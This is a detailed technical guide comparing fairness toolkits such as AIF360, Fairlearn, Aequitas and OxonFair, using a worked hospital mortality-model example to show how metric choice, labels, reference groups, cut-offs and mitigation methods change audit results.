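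The file needs to include each patient's flag as well as the score, because toolkits that turn scores into flags themselves may use different cut-offs, which would change every rate. Some functions use the scores instead of the flags. For example, AIF360's reference page lists a "generalized" true positive rate, which is the average score of the patients who had the outcome.

Researchers should record both the number each toolkit reports and its verdict, if there is one, because toolkits can match on either and differ on the other. They should also compute the confusion matrix in a few lines of code that use no toolkit, so they can check the toolkits' results against it.

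### One model, two groups

Suppose a hospital's mortality model produces the results below. The numbers are invented, and group A is the reference group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | 400 | 150 |
| Deaths flagged (TP) | 280 | 90 |
| Deaths not flagged (FN) | 120 | 60 |
| Survivors flagged (FP) | 360 | 119 |
| Survivors not flagged (TN) | 3,240 | 731 |
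| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Selection rate | 0.160 | 0.209 |
| Precision (PPV) | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The model performs worse for group B, missing a larger share of the deaths and raising more false alarms among the survivors.

AIF360's average odds difference, with group A's rates subtracted from group B's, is

½ × [(0.14 − 0.10) + (0.60 − 0.70)] = −0.03.

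The gaps partly cancel because group B's higher false positive rate adds to the measure and its lower true positive rate subtracts from it, although both are bad for group B. The measure is most sensitive when both rates are higher for one group because the model flags that group more often. It is least sensitive when the model is less accurate for one group, which is often what a hospital wants to detect.

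According to AIF360's page for the scikit-learn-style version of the function, a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. That is wrong when two equal and opposite gaps cancel out, as in this report's opening example. AIF360's *Issues* page includes a complaint from April 2024 that the measure is not a true relaxation of equalized odds.

Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, by default the larger of the two gaps, is 0.10 on the same file. With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, according to Fairlearn's documentation.

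Fairlearn's developers discussed AIF360's formula in the thread *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, after a contributor proposed adding an average to Fairlearn. One reviewer pointed out that gaps with opposite signs can cancel in AIF360's formula, and another was "very surprised" by this. The developers settled on an option that averages the absolute gaps, which gives 0.07 here. One of them also advised computing the two error rates separately so that any trade-off between them stays visible.

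AIF360 has functions that avoid the problem too, so the two packages disagree less than their best-known measures suggest:

| Function | Result |
|---|---|
| AIF360, average odds difference | −0.03 |
| AIF360, average absolute odds difference | 0.07 |
| AIF360, equalized odds difference | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference (default) | 0.10 |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference (mean) | 0.07 |

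The R package yardstick would also give 0.10, because its function, in *R/fair-equalized_odds.R*, takes the largest gap in sensitivity or specificity.

By default, Fairlearn compares the groups' rates with each other, but its "to_overall" option compares each group's rate with the rate for all patients together. The overall true positive rate is 370/550, or 0.67, so this option reduces the reported difference from 0.10 to 0.07. The overall rate is closer to group A's because most of the deaths were in that group.

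Aequitas reports ratios instead of differences. It divides each group's rate by the reference group's and, as Aequitas' *Understanding Output* explains, counts a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair in its standard example. Ghani, Saleiro and Hinkson (2018), in *Source code for src.aequitas.fairness*, set the same band as the default. Applied to the example, it gives a mixture of verdicts:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Verdict |
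|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1.40 | Fail |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.33 | Fail |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.98 | Pass |
| Selection rate | 0.160 | 0.209 | 1.31 | Fail |
| Share of all flags | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 | Fail |

In Aequitas, equalized odds requires a pass on both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, so this model fails.

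The last row of the table can mislead because the two toolkits use the name "statistical parity" for different measures. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives it as another name for demographic parity, which compares selection rates. Aequitas uses it to compare the groups' shares of all flags, and calls the comparison of selection rates "Impact Parity". Group B has a quarter of the flags mainly because it has a fifth of the patients. To reach a ratio of 0.8 on Aequitas's "Statistical Parity" while group A's flags stayed the same, the model would have to flag 512 of group B's 1,000 patients.

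### Ratios and differences

Which problem looks worse can depend on whether an analyst uses differences or ratios. In the example, the true positive rates differ by 10 percentage points and the false positive rates by only 4, so an analyst who looks at differences would worry more about missed deaths. Measured as ratios, the false positive rates are further from equal, at 1.40 compared with 0.86 for the true positive rates.

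Fairlearn's equalized odds difference and ratio can also reflect different kinds of error in the same predictions. Here, the difference of 0.10 comes from the true positive rate. The ratio function divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, for both true and false positives, and returns the smaller result by default, according to Fairlearn's documentation. That result is 0.10/0.14, or 0.71, and comes from the false positive rate. An analyst who switched from one function to the other would get no warning that the type of error had changed.

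Ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. The true positive rate and the false negative rate add up to 1, so the gap between groups is 10 points for both. But in Aequitas, the true positive rates pass with a ratio of 0.86, while the false negative rates fail with a ratio of 1.33. The two ratios move further apart as a model improves. If a model caught 98% of deaths in one group and 96% in the other, the ratio of true positive rates would be 0.98 and the ratio of false negative rates would be 2.

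When rates are low, a small difference between groups can produce a ratio that suggests a large disparity. SolasAI, another toolkit, lets users set a minimum difference in rates, below which it does not treat a disparity as significant. In its example, 1% of Black applicants and 2.5% of White applicants receive offers. The ratio is only 0.4, but the toolkit does not treat the disparity as significant because the difference of 1.5 percentage points is below the 2-point minimum.

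Such a minimum would suit some hospital measures but not others. A gap of 1.5 points in false alarms may matter little, whereas the same gap in missed sepsis could mean several deaths a year in a large hospital. The underlying counts help show how much a gap matters. If group B had group A's error rates, the model would flag 15 more of the group B patients who died and 34 fewer of those who survived.

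### Adding a third group

Suppose the cohort also includes group C, with 200 patients and 20 deaths. In this group, the model flags 10 of the patients who died and 18 of the 180 who survived, so its true positive rate is 0.50 and its false positive rate is 0.10.

Fairlearn's equalized odds difference doubles to 0.20, which is the gap in true positive rates between groups A and C. Its "mean" option gives 0.12, but that figure averages gaps between two different pairs of groups, because the widest gap in false positive rates is between A and B.

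To fit AIF360's two-group measures, an analyst might pool B and C. The pooled true positive rate is 100/170, or 0.59, and the pooled false positive rate is 137/1,030, or 0.13. The average odds difference is then about −0.04, almost unchanged. AIF360's equalized odds difference, which matched Fairlearn's with two groups, is now 0.11 compared with Fairlearn's 0.20. Group C has the lowest true positive rate of the three groups, but it accounts for only 20 of the 170 deaths in the pool, so it barely affects the result.

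Pooling can also reverse an audit's result. Group B's selection rate is 1.31 times group A's, which exceeds the 1.25 limit. Adding group C to the pool lowers the ratio to 1.23, which passes, although the model's predictions for group B are unchanged.

The choice of reference group matters more with three groups than with two. With two, swapping the reference turns a ratio of 1.40 into 0.71, and both fall outside the band of 0.8 to 1.25. With three, the choice also determines which pairs the toolkit compares. If A is the reference, group C's true positive rate has a ratio of 0.71 and fails. If B is the reference, C's ratio is 0.83 and A's is 1.17, so both pass. Aequitas fails an attribute if any of its groups fails, so the choice of reference alone could determine whether "race" or "age" passes.

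According to its PyPI page, Aequitas lets the user name a reference group, or it can select the largest group or the one with the lowest value of the measure. Under the lowest-value rule, the reference group can differ between measures. In the example, it would be A for the false negative rate and C for the true positive rate.

### Which label is favorable

An analyst using AIF360 could reasonably set survival as the "favorable" label. The package's equal opportunity difference would then compare how often the model correctly predicts survival, which is specificity. For groups A and B, the difference is 0.86 − 0.90 = −0.04. If death is the favorable label instead, the same function compares sensitivity and gives 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. A hospital worried about missed deaths needs the sensitivity gap, but with survival as the favorable label, the equal opportunity difference would show a gap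 less than half that size.

Switching the label affects other measures differently:

| AIF360 measure | Death flag is favorable | Survival is favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Average odds difference | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Equalized odds difference | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Statistical parity difference | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Disparate impact (ratio of selection rates) | 1.31 | 0.94 |

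The equalized odds difference is unaffected because it already considers both kinds of error and ignores the sign. Disparate impact changes the most. The model flags 16% of group A and 21% of group B, a large relative difference, but leaves 84% and 79% unflagged, a small one. A hospital that used the 0.8 to 1.25 band would fail the model under one label and pass it under the other.

A toolkit's interpretation of a metric's sign also needs checking against how the model is used. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* explains that a positive statistical parity difference means the privileged group is at a disadvantage. For the mortality model, that would mean group A is worse off because it gets fewer flags. This makes sense if a flag brings extra care, but not if it leads doctors to discuss withdrawing treatment.

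Defaults can settle these questions without the analyst noticing. AIF360's scikit-learn-style function for average odds difference treats label 1 as positive and group 1 as privileged unless the user chooses otherwise. If the file codes death as 1, the label default is correct. But if it codes group B as 1 and group A as 0, the function treats B as the privileged group and returns +0.03 instead of −0.03.

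### Pass and fail cut-offs

Toolkits do not share a definition of "fair enough". Fairlearn's equalized odds functions return a number, and the user decides whether it is fair enough. In TrustyAI, a model is considered reasonably fair if its statistical parity difference is between −0.1 and 0.1. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* uses the same range as the acceptable one for the average odds difference. Bellamy and colleagues built a web demonstration for AIF360 that used colors to mark values as fair or biased.

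The example passes both ±0.1 rules, with a statistical parity difference of 0.05 and an average odds difference of −0.03. It fails Aequitas's band on selection rates and both error rates. A hospital could therefore get a good or bad report from the same predictions, depending on which toolkit's documentation its analyst followed.

Aequitas's band follows the 80% rule, which US agencies use to screen hiring decisions for disparate impact. There is no obvious reason why a limit used for hiring rates should also suit missed deaths, a very different quantity. Weerts and colleagues keep legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation for a related reason, citing a paper that criticizes fairness researchers for treating the 80% rule as if it were the law on disparate impact.

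The cut-off τ is defined differently in the guide to Aequitas's reports and in the code by Ghani and colleagues. In the guide, τ is the permitted departure from equality, so τ = 20% gives a band of 0.8 to 1.25. In the code, tau is the lower limit of the band, 0.8 by default. An analyst who entered the guide's 20% as 0.2 in the code would get a band of 0.2 to 5, and every ratio in the Aequitas table above would pass.

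A hospital would do better to work with clinicians to set its own limits before the audit, then apply them to the raw rates from whichever toolkit it uses. It might allow a gap of up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity and a larger gap in false alarm rates.

### Conflicts that no setting can remove

Some disagreements reflect the patients and not the software. Among flagged patients, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) / PPV. If p is the share of a group of n patients who die, the number of false positives is also FPR × (1 − p) × n, and the number of true positives is TPR × p × n. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives the formula from the first section:

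FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Dai and Xiao (2025) credit this result to Alexandra Chouldechova in *Embracing Contradiction*. The result explains why the example passes on precision but fails on error rates. The death rate is 10% in group A and 15% in group B, so the odds of death, p / (1 − p), are 59% higher in B. Precision can be nearly equal only if B has a higher false positive rate, a lower true positive rate or both, and here it has both.

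Improving the model for group B would not remove the conflict. If it flagged 70% of deaths and 10% of survivors in group B, as it does in group A, equalized odds would hold. But group B would have 105 true positives and 85 false positives, so its precision would be 55%, compared with 44% in group A. The ratio would be 1.26, and Aequitas would fail the model on precision. If the hospital required equal precision and equal sensitivity instead, group B's false positive rate would have to be 16%.

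In *What is Fair?*, a review of fairness in health research, Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) extend the point to independence, separation and sufficiency, the three families of criteria. No two of these can generally hold together unless the outcome is equally common in every group. Disease rates often vary with age or sex, so clinical models seldom meet that condition. Gao and colleagues add that health researchers rarely use independence measures such as demographic parity, because forcing equal selection rates may stop a model from learning a real difference in risk.

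These theorems concern exact equality, but a hospital can usually accept small gaps. Dai and Xiao describe work by Bell and colleagues that found, across 18 real-world datasets, many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting measures at once.

The worked example can be adjusted to do the same. If the model flagged 95 of group B's 150 deaths and 102 of its 850 survivors, group B's ratios to group A would be 1.20 for false positives, 1.22 for false negatives, 0.90 for true positives, 1.10 for precision and 1.23 for selection rate. All five are inside Aequitas's band, despite the unequal death rates. The share of unflagged patients who die, another Aequitas measure, would still fail because it is nearly twice as high in group B. Getting these results would also require a more accurate model, because lowering the cut-off for group B to catch more deaths would normally raise false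 alarms too.

When fairness measures conflict, someone has to decide which errors matter more. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* attributes the conflict to different ideas of what is fair and concludes that no mathematical method can resolve it. Gao and colleagues suggest choosing a measure based on the clinical harm that errors cause. Equal opportunity suits a model whose missed cases do the most damage, such as one that reads chest X-rays. Equalized odds suits emergency screening for COVID-19, where a missed case goes unmonitored and a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests.

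Dai and Xiao would rather keep the contradictory measures, because each represents a view of fairness that some people hold, and dropping one removes that view from the evaluation. This is good advice for an audit, since reporting ten measures takes little more work than reporting one, but it is harder to follow when a hospital has to choose a single risk threshold.

### FairLogue's two readings of one cohort

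The clearest clinical example of conflicting audits comes from within a single toolkit. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a Python package for intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as race and gender, and tests it on 3,880 people with glaucoma from version 8 of the All of Us data. A logistic regression model with 56 predictors estimated who would need glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis, and 726 people (18.7%) did. The model was moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.709.

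The first analysis was observational, meaning that it counted the model's errors in each group of the test set:

| Group | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| White | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Female | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Male | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Black women | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Black men | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| White women | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| White men | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The gap in true positive rates was 0.08 by race and 0.17 by gender, but 0.33 across the four groups defined by both race and gender. The model missed 55% of the White men who needed surgery and 22% of the White women. An audit by race alone would have averaged those two groups and shown a modest gap in favor of Black patients.

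Souligne and Subbian conclude that auditing one attribute at a time can hide larger disparities. Their figures support this, although part of the increase in the gap when attributes are combined is unavoidable. The rate for White patients is a weighted average of the rates for White men and White women, so the widest gap between subgroups cannot be smaller than the gap between the merged groups. Sampling error in small groups tends to widen the subgroup gap further.

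The test set was meant to hold a fifth of the data, or 776 people, but the women and men in it add up to 835. The team upsampled some records to balance the data, so copies of some patients may have ended up in the test set.

The second, counterfactual analysis used the same model and data to test whether the gaps were larger than they would be if group membership were random. FairLogue predicted outcome probabilities from the patients' other characteristics, used them to estimate each group's error rates, and measured the differences between groups. It then repeated the calculation 200 times with the group labels shuffled, to show what a perfectly fair model might produce. The comparison gives a "u-value", for which Souligne and Subbian had set an acceptable limit of 0.1. All the u-values were close to zero, which means that the gaps were consistent with chance.

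One of FairLogue's two analyses found a 33-point gap in sensitivity, and the other found no sign that the model's errors depended on group. Two teams that each ran a different one could have published opposite conclusions about the same model.

The readings differ because the analyses measure different things. The observational analysis shows who the model misses. The counterfactual one tests whether group membership itself explains the errors after accounting for the model's other information about the patients. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values shrink toward zero whenever group and outcome are only weakly related, regardless of the model, so low values in that case don't prove fairness. They think this may have happened here and recommend reading the two analyses together. The observational result should matter more to a hospital, since the White men whom the model misses go unflagged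 whatever the cause.

Other toolkits could check FairLogue's observational component. Souligne and Subbian write that existing packages mostly compare groups on one attribute at a time, but Fairlearn accepts several sensitive features and calculates its measures for every combination of them, according to its documentation. The check would require a saved file of predictions, because FairLogue's component normally splits the data and trains the model itself.

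### Which disagreements disappear

The disagreements in the worked example have seven causes, and researchers can deal with each before comparing toolkits:

| Cause | Effect in the example | How to align the toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | −0.03 or 0.10 for equalized odds | Choose a formula first, then find the function in each package that computes it |
| Sign | −0.03 or +0.03 | Fix the order of subtraction |
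| Ratio or difference | 1.40 or 0.04 for false positives | Export each group's rates and calculate both |
| Reference group | Group C fails against A and passes against B | Name the same group in every package |
| Pooling | 0.11 with B and C pooled, 0.20 without | Run two-group functions once for each pair |
| Label direction | −0.10 or −0.04 for equal opportunity | Code death as 1 and declare it the positive or favorable label |
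| Cut-off | Selection rates pass at ±0.1 and fail at 0.8 to 1.25 | Apply one written rule to every result |

Once these settings match, the toolkits should agree to the last decimal place for any model that gives a yes-or-no flag, because every rate in the example is one count divided by another. Any remaining difference would point to a bug or a misread setting. This conclusion is based on the formulas, not on a published test with patient data, but a team could check it in an afternoon.

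Checking one toolkit's results against another's is informative only if each does its own calculations. Oracle's Guardian AI, for example, passes its more complicated measures to AIF360, according to a comment in its *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model*. Agreement between the two on those measures would not be independent confirmation.

The toolkits are most likely to show a real difference in how they handle empty cells. If nobody in a small group died, its true positive rate is 0/0, and each package needs a rule for handling the undefined value. In a comment in the Aequitas code, Ghani and colleagues write that when one of two required measures is undefined, the other should determine whether the group passes, but the line below the comment passes a group only if both measures pass. Researchers could test how each toolkit handles this case by adding an invented group with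 no deaths to the test file.

When a model predicts a quantity, such as days in hospital or cost, matching the settings is not enough, because exact fairness measures are too hard to compute and software has to approximate them. *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2024) tests whether different approximations of the same measure rank models in the same order. The researchers trained 22 models on each of three tasks: predicting students' grades, violent crime and insurance costs.

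Two of the four methods for demographic parity agreed closely on every task, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. Another pair agreed well on grades, at 0.97, but poorly on insurance costs, at 0.22. The two methods for equalized odds had a slightly negative correlation on insurance costs, so a model that looked fairer by one method tended slightly to look less fair by the other. Of the three tasks, predicting insurance costs is the closest to working with hospital data. A hospital that audits predicted lengths of stay should therefore report both the fairness measure and the method used to approximate it.

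## Comparing mitigation methods across toolkits

Two toolkits that audit the same predictions should give the same results once their settings match. Mitigation methods are harder to align because each has its own objective and many use random numbers.

Before comparing two versions of a method, researchers need to know what data each takes, what it optimizes and whether it needs the patient's group as an input at prediction time. The calculations below reuse the audit example, in which the model flags 70% of patients who died and 10% of survivors in group A, and 60% and 14% in group B.

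### Reweighing and other changes to the data

Reweighing gives each training patient a weight that depends only on the patient's group g and outcome y:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The top of the fraction is the share of patients who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated. The bottom is the share who actually have it. If the training data had the same mix of patients as the audit example, the weights would be:

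| | Patients | Weight | Weighted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, died | 400 | 1.10 | 440 |
| Group A, survived | 3,600 | 0.99 | 3,560 |
| Group B, died | 150 | 0.73 | 110 |
| Group B, survived | 850 | 1.05 | 890 |

After reweighing, both groups have a weighted death rate of 11%. Reweighing removes the link between group and outcome from the training data. This pushes the model toward demographic parity rather than equalized odds, but the method does not optimize any property of the model's predictions.

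There is a clinical reason to question this, because reweighing gives less weight to deaths in the group that dies more often. If a model can learn each group's risk exactly, the weights multiply its predicted odds of death by 0.70 (0.73 / 1.05) in group B and by 1.11 in group A. A patient with a true risk of 30% would then get a prediction of 23% in group B but 32% in group A, so a hospital with a 25% cut-off would flag only the patient in group A. Reweighing is easier to defend when the difference in outcomes comes from biased records, such as a diagnosis that doctors give more readily to one group.

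AIF360 has two versions of reweighing. In the AIF360 source code, the older version handles two groups and multiplies any weights the patients already have. According to the AIF360 reference page, the newer version calculates a weight for every group and can also use combinations of attributes.

The two versions can adjust a small group's weights in opposite directions. Group C in the audit example has 200 patients and 20 deaths. If an analyst pools C with B to suit the older version, deaths in group C get a weight of 0.77. The newer version treats C separately and gives the same deaths a weight of 1.10, because C's death rate is below average.

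Weerts and colleagues do not list a stand-alone reweighing method in Fairlearn. Researchers can still check AIF360's weights with a few lines of their own code and pass them to any base model that accepts weights. Swapping the favorable label or the privileged group, two of the settings that caused trouble in the audit, does not change the weights. The trained model needs the patient's group at prediction time only if group is one of its predictors.

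Other pre-processing methods change the patients' features. One of these, learned fair representations (2013), is available in both AIF360 and Fairlearn. It describes each patient as a mixture of a few artificial "prototype" patients. The prototypes are chosen so that the average mixture is similar in both groups, while each patient's mixture still predicts the outcome and preserves most of the original data. The user sets the weight of each goal, so a comparison has to use the same weights and the same number of prototypes in both packages.

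AIF360's disparate impact remover and Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover are different methods, although they look like counterparts. The disparate impact remover shifts each feature's values to make its distribution similar across groups, while keeping the order of patients within each group. CorrelationRemover removes only linear correlation with the protected attribute. A difference in their results would therefore not be evidence of the quality of either package's code.

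### Exponentiated gradient

Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published exponentiated gradient in 2018. It works as a game between a learner, which tries to make few errors, and a constraint-setter, which penalizes breaches of the chosen fairness criterion. The two players push the same quantity in opposite directions:

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ × [violationₖ(Q) − ε].

Q is the classifier, ε is the permitted violation, and each λₖ is the penalty on one fairness constraint, such as "group B's true positive rate must not fall below the overall rate". The learner chooses Q to make L small, and the constraint-setter chooses the penalties to make it large. Each round has four steps:

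1. The constraint-setter raises the penalties on the constraints that the current classifier breaks.
2. The software converts the penalties into new patient weights, for instance by giving more weight to deaths in a group whose true positive rate is too low.
3. The learner retrains the base model on the reweighted patients.
4. The software adds the new model to a collection and stops if neither player could gain much by changing its choice.

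The result is a randomized classifier, a set of models with a probability assigned to each. The software uses these probabilities to draw one model for each prediction. The same patient could therefore be flagged on one run but not the next, so researchers need to fix the random seed and repeat the test with other seeds.

Fairlearn's *Reductions* explains that the reductions method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights on patient records. The method needs the protected attribute during training but not at prediction time, which suits hospitals that do not want a patient's race to enter a live prediction. However, it retrains the base model repeatedly, so researchers can hold the type of model constant but not the trained model.

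Fairlearn's disparity bound limits the difference between each group's rate and the rate for all patients together, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound. In the audit example, the true positive rate is 0.67 overall, 0.70 for group A and 0.60 for group B. This model would satisfy a bound of 0.08 without any change, despite the gap of 10 percentage points between the groups.

The default objective counts every error equally, which makes it a poor fit for rare outcomes. The audit example's model makes 659 errors in 5,000 patients. A model that flagged nobody would make only 550, and it would satisfy equalized odds because its true and false positive rates would be zero in both groups. Fairlearn lets the user weight the two kinds of error separately. Its documentation gives an example in which a missed case has a weight of 0.9 and a false alarm 0.1. With those weights, the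 audit model's errors would total 210, compared with 495 for the model that flags nobody. AIF360 lists no such parameter for its version.

AIF360 runs Fairlearn's code for exponentiated gradient reduction, and the older of AIF360's two interfaces calls that code through the newer one, according to AIF360's *demo exponentiated gradient reduction.ipynb*.

AIF360's notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb* uses US census records to predict income. Exponentiated gradient reduction trained 29 models and reduced the average absolute odds gap between men and women from 0.093 to 0.024, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.4%. The notebook then repeats the run with a constraint object taken directly from Fairlearn, and the results match to every printed digit.

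The packages can still produce different results because AIF360 adds its own processing around the shared code. Their main numerical defaults are the same, including a limit of 50 rounds, according to the Fairlearn reference page. But AIF360 removes the protected attribute from the training data by default, whereas Fairlearn trains on all the columns the user supplies. If sex is the protected attribute and an analyst leaves it in the patient table, Fairlearn would train on it but AIF360 would not.

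Grid search, the other method that AIF360 takes from Fairlearn, tries a range of penalties and returns the single best model. Its predictions are therefore deterministic (AIF360, *demo grid search reduction regression sklearn.ipynb*).

Holistic AI may offer a second implementation of exponentiated gradient. Its *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.inprocessing.exponentiated_gradient.transformer* imports the algorithm from the company's own package. That package's code could still be adapted from Fairlearn, so researchers should compare the two implementations before treating them as independent.

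### Equalized odds after training

AIF360 and Fairlearn each implement the 2016 equalized odds method, and both versions need the patient's group at prediction time. AIF360's version changes a model's flags, while Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer normally works from the model's risk scores.

IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py*, the source file for AIF360's version, sets up a linear program with two unknowns for each group: the probability that a flagged patient keeps the flag and the probability that an unflagged patient receives one. The program requires both groups to have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). Within that constraint, it minimizes the sum of FPR − TPR over both groups, which is equivalent to maximizing balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

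For the audit example, the best solution leaves group B unchanged and moves group A to B's rates. If k is the probability that a flagged patient in group A keeps the flag and a is the probability that an unflagged one receives it, then

0.70k + 0.30a = 0.60 for the patients who died, and

0.10k + 0.90a = 0.14 for the survivors.

The solution is k = 0.83 and a = 0.063, so AIF360 would remove 17% of group A's flags at random and flag about 6% of the group's unflagged patients. In group A, the model would then miss about 40 more deaths and raise 144 more false alarms, with no change for group B.

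ThresholdOptimizer has more options because it uses scores, which allow many possible cut-offs. The Fairlearn user guide demonstrates it on hospital readmission data. In that example, the method equalizes true positive rates between women and men by flagging all women with a score above 0.110 and 37% of those between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the cut-off is almost always 0.104.

Equalized odds requires more randomness. When the guide applies it across racial groups in the same data, the method ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients and flags 51% of those at random. It ignores the score for only 7% of white patients. The model ranks risk best for Asian patients, so the method has to degrade their predictions most to match the other groups. The guide warns about this "leveling down" and says a random chance of a positive prediction is unacceptable in some settings.

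Several settings separate the two versions:

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | True outcomes and flags | True outcomes and, by default, scores |
| Number of groups | Two | Two or more |
| Objective | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy by default, or balanced accuracy |
| Source of randomness | Which patients' flags change | Which cut-off applies, and whether the score counts |
| Base model | Left as it is | Retrained unless the user sets "prefit" |

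The objective alone can reverse the result. If researchers gave Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer the audit example's flags instead of its scores and left the objective at accuracy, it would flag nobody, because that is the most accurate solution that satisfies equalized odds. AIF360's method would flag about one patient in five given the same flags. With the scores, ThresholdOptimizer might flag some patients, because it could choose a higher cut-off at which most flags are correct.

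Researchers can remove this difference by setting Fairlearn's objective to balanced accuracy, its prediction method to "predict" so that it uses flags, and "prefit" to true so that it keeps the trained model. The formulas then give the same probabilities as AIF360's, 0.83 and 0.063, apart from small rounding effects. Fairlearn would express them differently, by ignoring the model for about 20% of group A and flagging 14% of those patients at random.

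Two studies that both report "Fairlearn with default settings" may have used different inputs for ThresholdOptimizer, depending on the Fairlearn version. According to the Fairlearn reference page, ThresholdOptimizer used flags by default until version 0.10, which switched the default to scores. Version 0.13 added a tolerance that allows small gaps, though not for equalized odds.

AIF360 also has a "calibrated" equalized odds method, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary one. It adjusts scores instead of flags and aims to preserve calibration. Its default cut-off, listed on the AIF360 reference page, is 0.5, which is too high for many mortality models. It should not replace the ordinary method in a comparison with Fairlearn.

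### Predictions for one patient at a time

Even with matched probabilities, AIF360's and Fairlearn's versions may behave differently on a ward. Fairlearn makes a separate random draw for each patient. AIF360 multiplies the number of patients in a batch by the probability, rounds down and changes that many flags.

Rounding hardly matters when all 5,000 patients are in one file, because AIF360 would remove 108 of group A's 640 flags instead of the exact 108.8. But if a hospital runs the model each time a patient arrives, each batch contains one person. 17% of one flag rounds down to zero, so AIF360 would never change a flag in group A. The live system would have the same gap as before, even though a retrospective test would show equalized odds.

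In a May 2023 build, the R package mlr3fairness adapts AIF360's code but rounds up (*R/PipeOpEOd.R*). For group A patients who arrive one at a time, rounding up would remove every flag and flag every unflagged patient. The true positive rate would fall from 70% to 30%, and the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 90%.

The same file has two other apparent errors. For the second group, it writes back patients' existing labels, so their predictions never change. This does no harm in the example, where group B needs no change, but if the analyst named B as the privileged group, the whole gap would remain. The alpha setting is meant to soften the correction, but it reduces the probability of keeping a flag. At half strength, it would remove nearly 60% of group A's flags instead of 17%.

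Later releases may have corrected these errors, so a hospital using another version should check. The errors are still one reason to compare toolkits as well as methods. Two files with the same linear program can give opposite predictions for the same patient because one rounds down and the other rounds up. A toolkit comparison should therefore process the test patients both as a batch and one by one.

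### Reject option classification and OxonFair

Reject option classification changes predictions only for patients whose scores fall within a band around the cut-off. In that band, it gives the favorable label to everyone in the unprivileged group and the unfavorable label to everyone in the privileged group. AIF360 searches for the cut-off and band width that give the best balanced accuracy within a limit on disparity. The method needs each patient's score and group, but its predictions are deterministic.

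The result depends heavily on which label the analyst declares favorable. If it is the death flag, borderline patients in group B receive flags. If it is survival, the same patients lose those flags, and the model misses even more of group B's deaths.

The choice of fairness measure also matters. AIF360's *demo reject option classification.ipynb* offers three measures and sets the limits at ±0.05. The audit example's model is already within those limits on two of them, with a statistical parity difference of 0.049 and an average odds difference of −0.03. Only the equal opportunity difference, at −0.10, is outside the limits and would require the method to narrow the gap in missed deaths.

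OxonFair, a toolkit from the University of Oxford, sets thresholds more flexibly. It gives each group its own threshold and flags a patient whose score is at least that high (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The user chooses one measure to optimize and one to constrain, and either can be any measure built from the confusion matrix. A hospital could, for example, maximize precision while requiring a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group.

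To find the thresholds, OxonFair sorts each group's patients by score and keeps running counts of deaths and survivors. These counts give the confusion matrix for any threshold without another pass through the data. OxonFair tests combinations of thresholds across groups, so the work grows exponentially with the number of groups. If a patient's group is unknown at prediction time, a second model estimates it, but OxonFair still needs the true groups in the data used to set the thresholds.

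Delaney and colleagues compared OxonFair with Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method, using standard learning algorithms with default settings. The table shows the results on test data, where the gap is the difference in true positive rates between groups:

| Model and data | Fairlearn accuracy | Fairlearn gap | OxonFair accuracy | OxonFair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census income | 81% | 8.8% | 81% | 1.1% |
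| Random forest, census income | 86% | 7.5% | 86% | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, myocardial infarction | 89% | 11.8% | 87% | 2.9% |

Fairlearn's models had 100% accuracy on the training data, which explains the result. A model that has memorized its training patients has a true positive rate of 100% in every group, so there is no gap to penalize. OxonFair set its thresholds on held-out validation data, where the gaps were visible.

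The finding is a good warning about overfitting but weak evidence that OxonFair is the better toolkit. The tests compared a Fairlearn method that retrains the model with an OxonFair method that adjusts cut-offs after training. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer is a closer counterpart to the OxonFair method. Delaney and colleagues write that Fairlearn does not support validation data, but a user can give ThresholdOptimizer a trained model and fit the cut-offs on data from held-out patients. The tests also date from 2024, and Fairlearn has had several releases since.

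OxonFair's speed advantage depended on the number of groups. With two racial groups in the census data, Fairlearn's method took 20 seconds and OxonFair took less than one. With five groups, Fairlearn's method took 47 seconds and OxonFair took 43.5. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that randomized thresholds can outperform a single fixed threshold per group. A hospital might still accept the slightly worse result of fixed thresholds so that the same patient gets the same answer every time.

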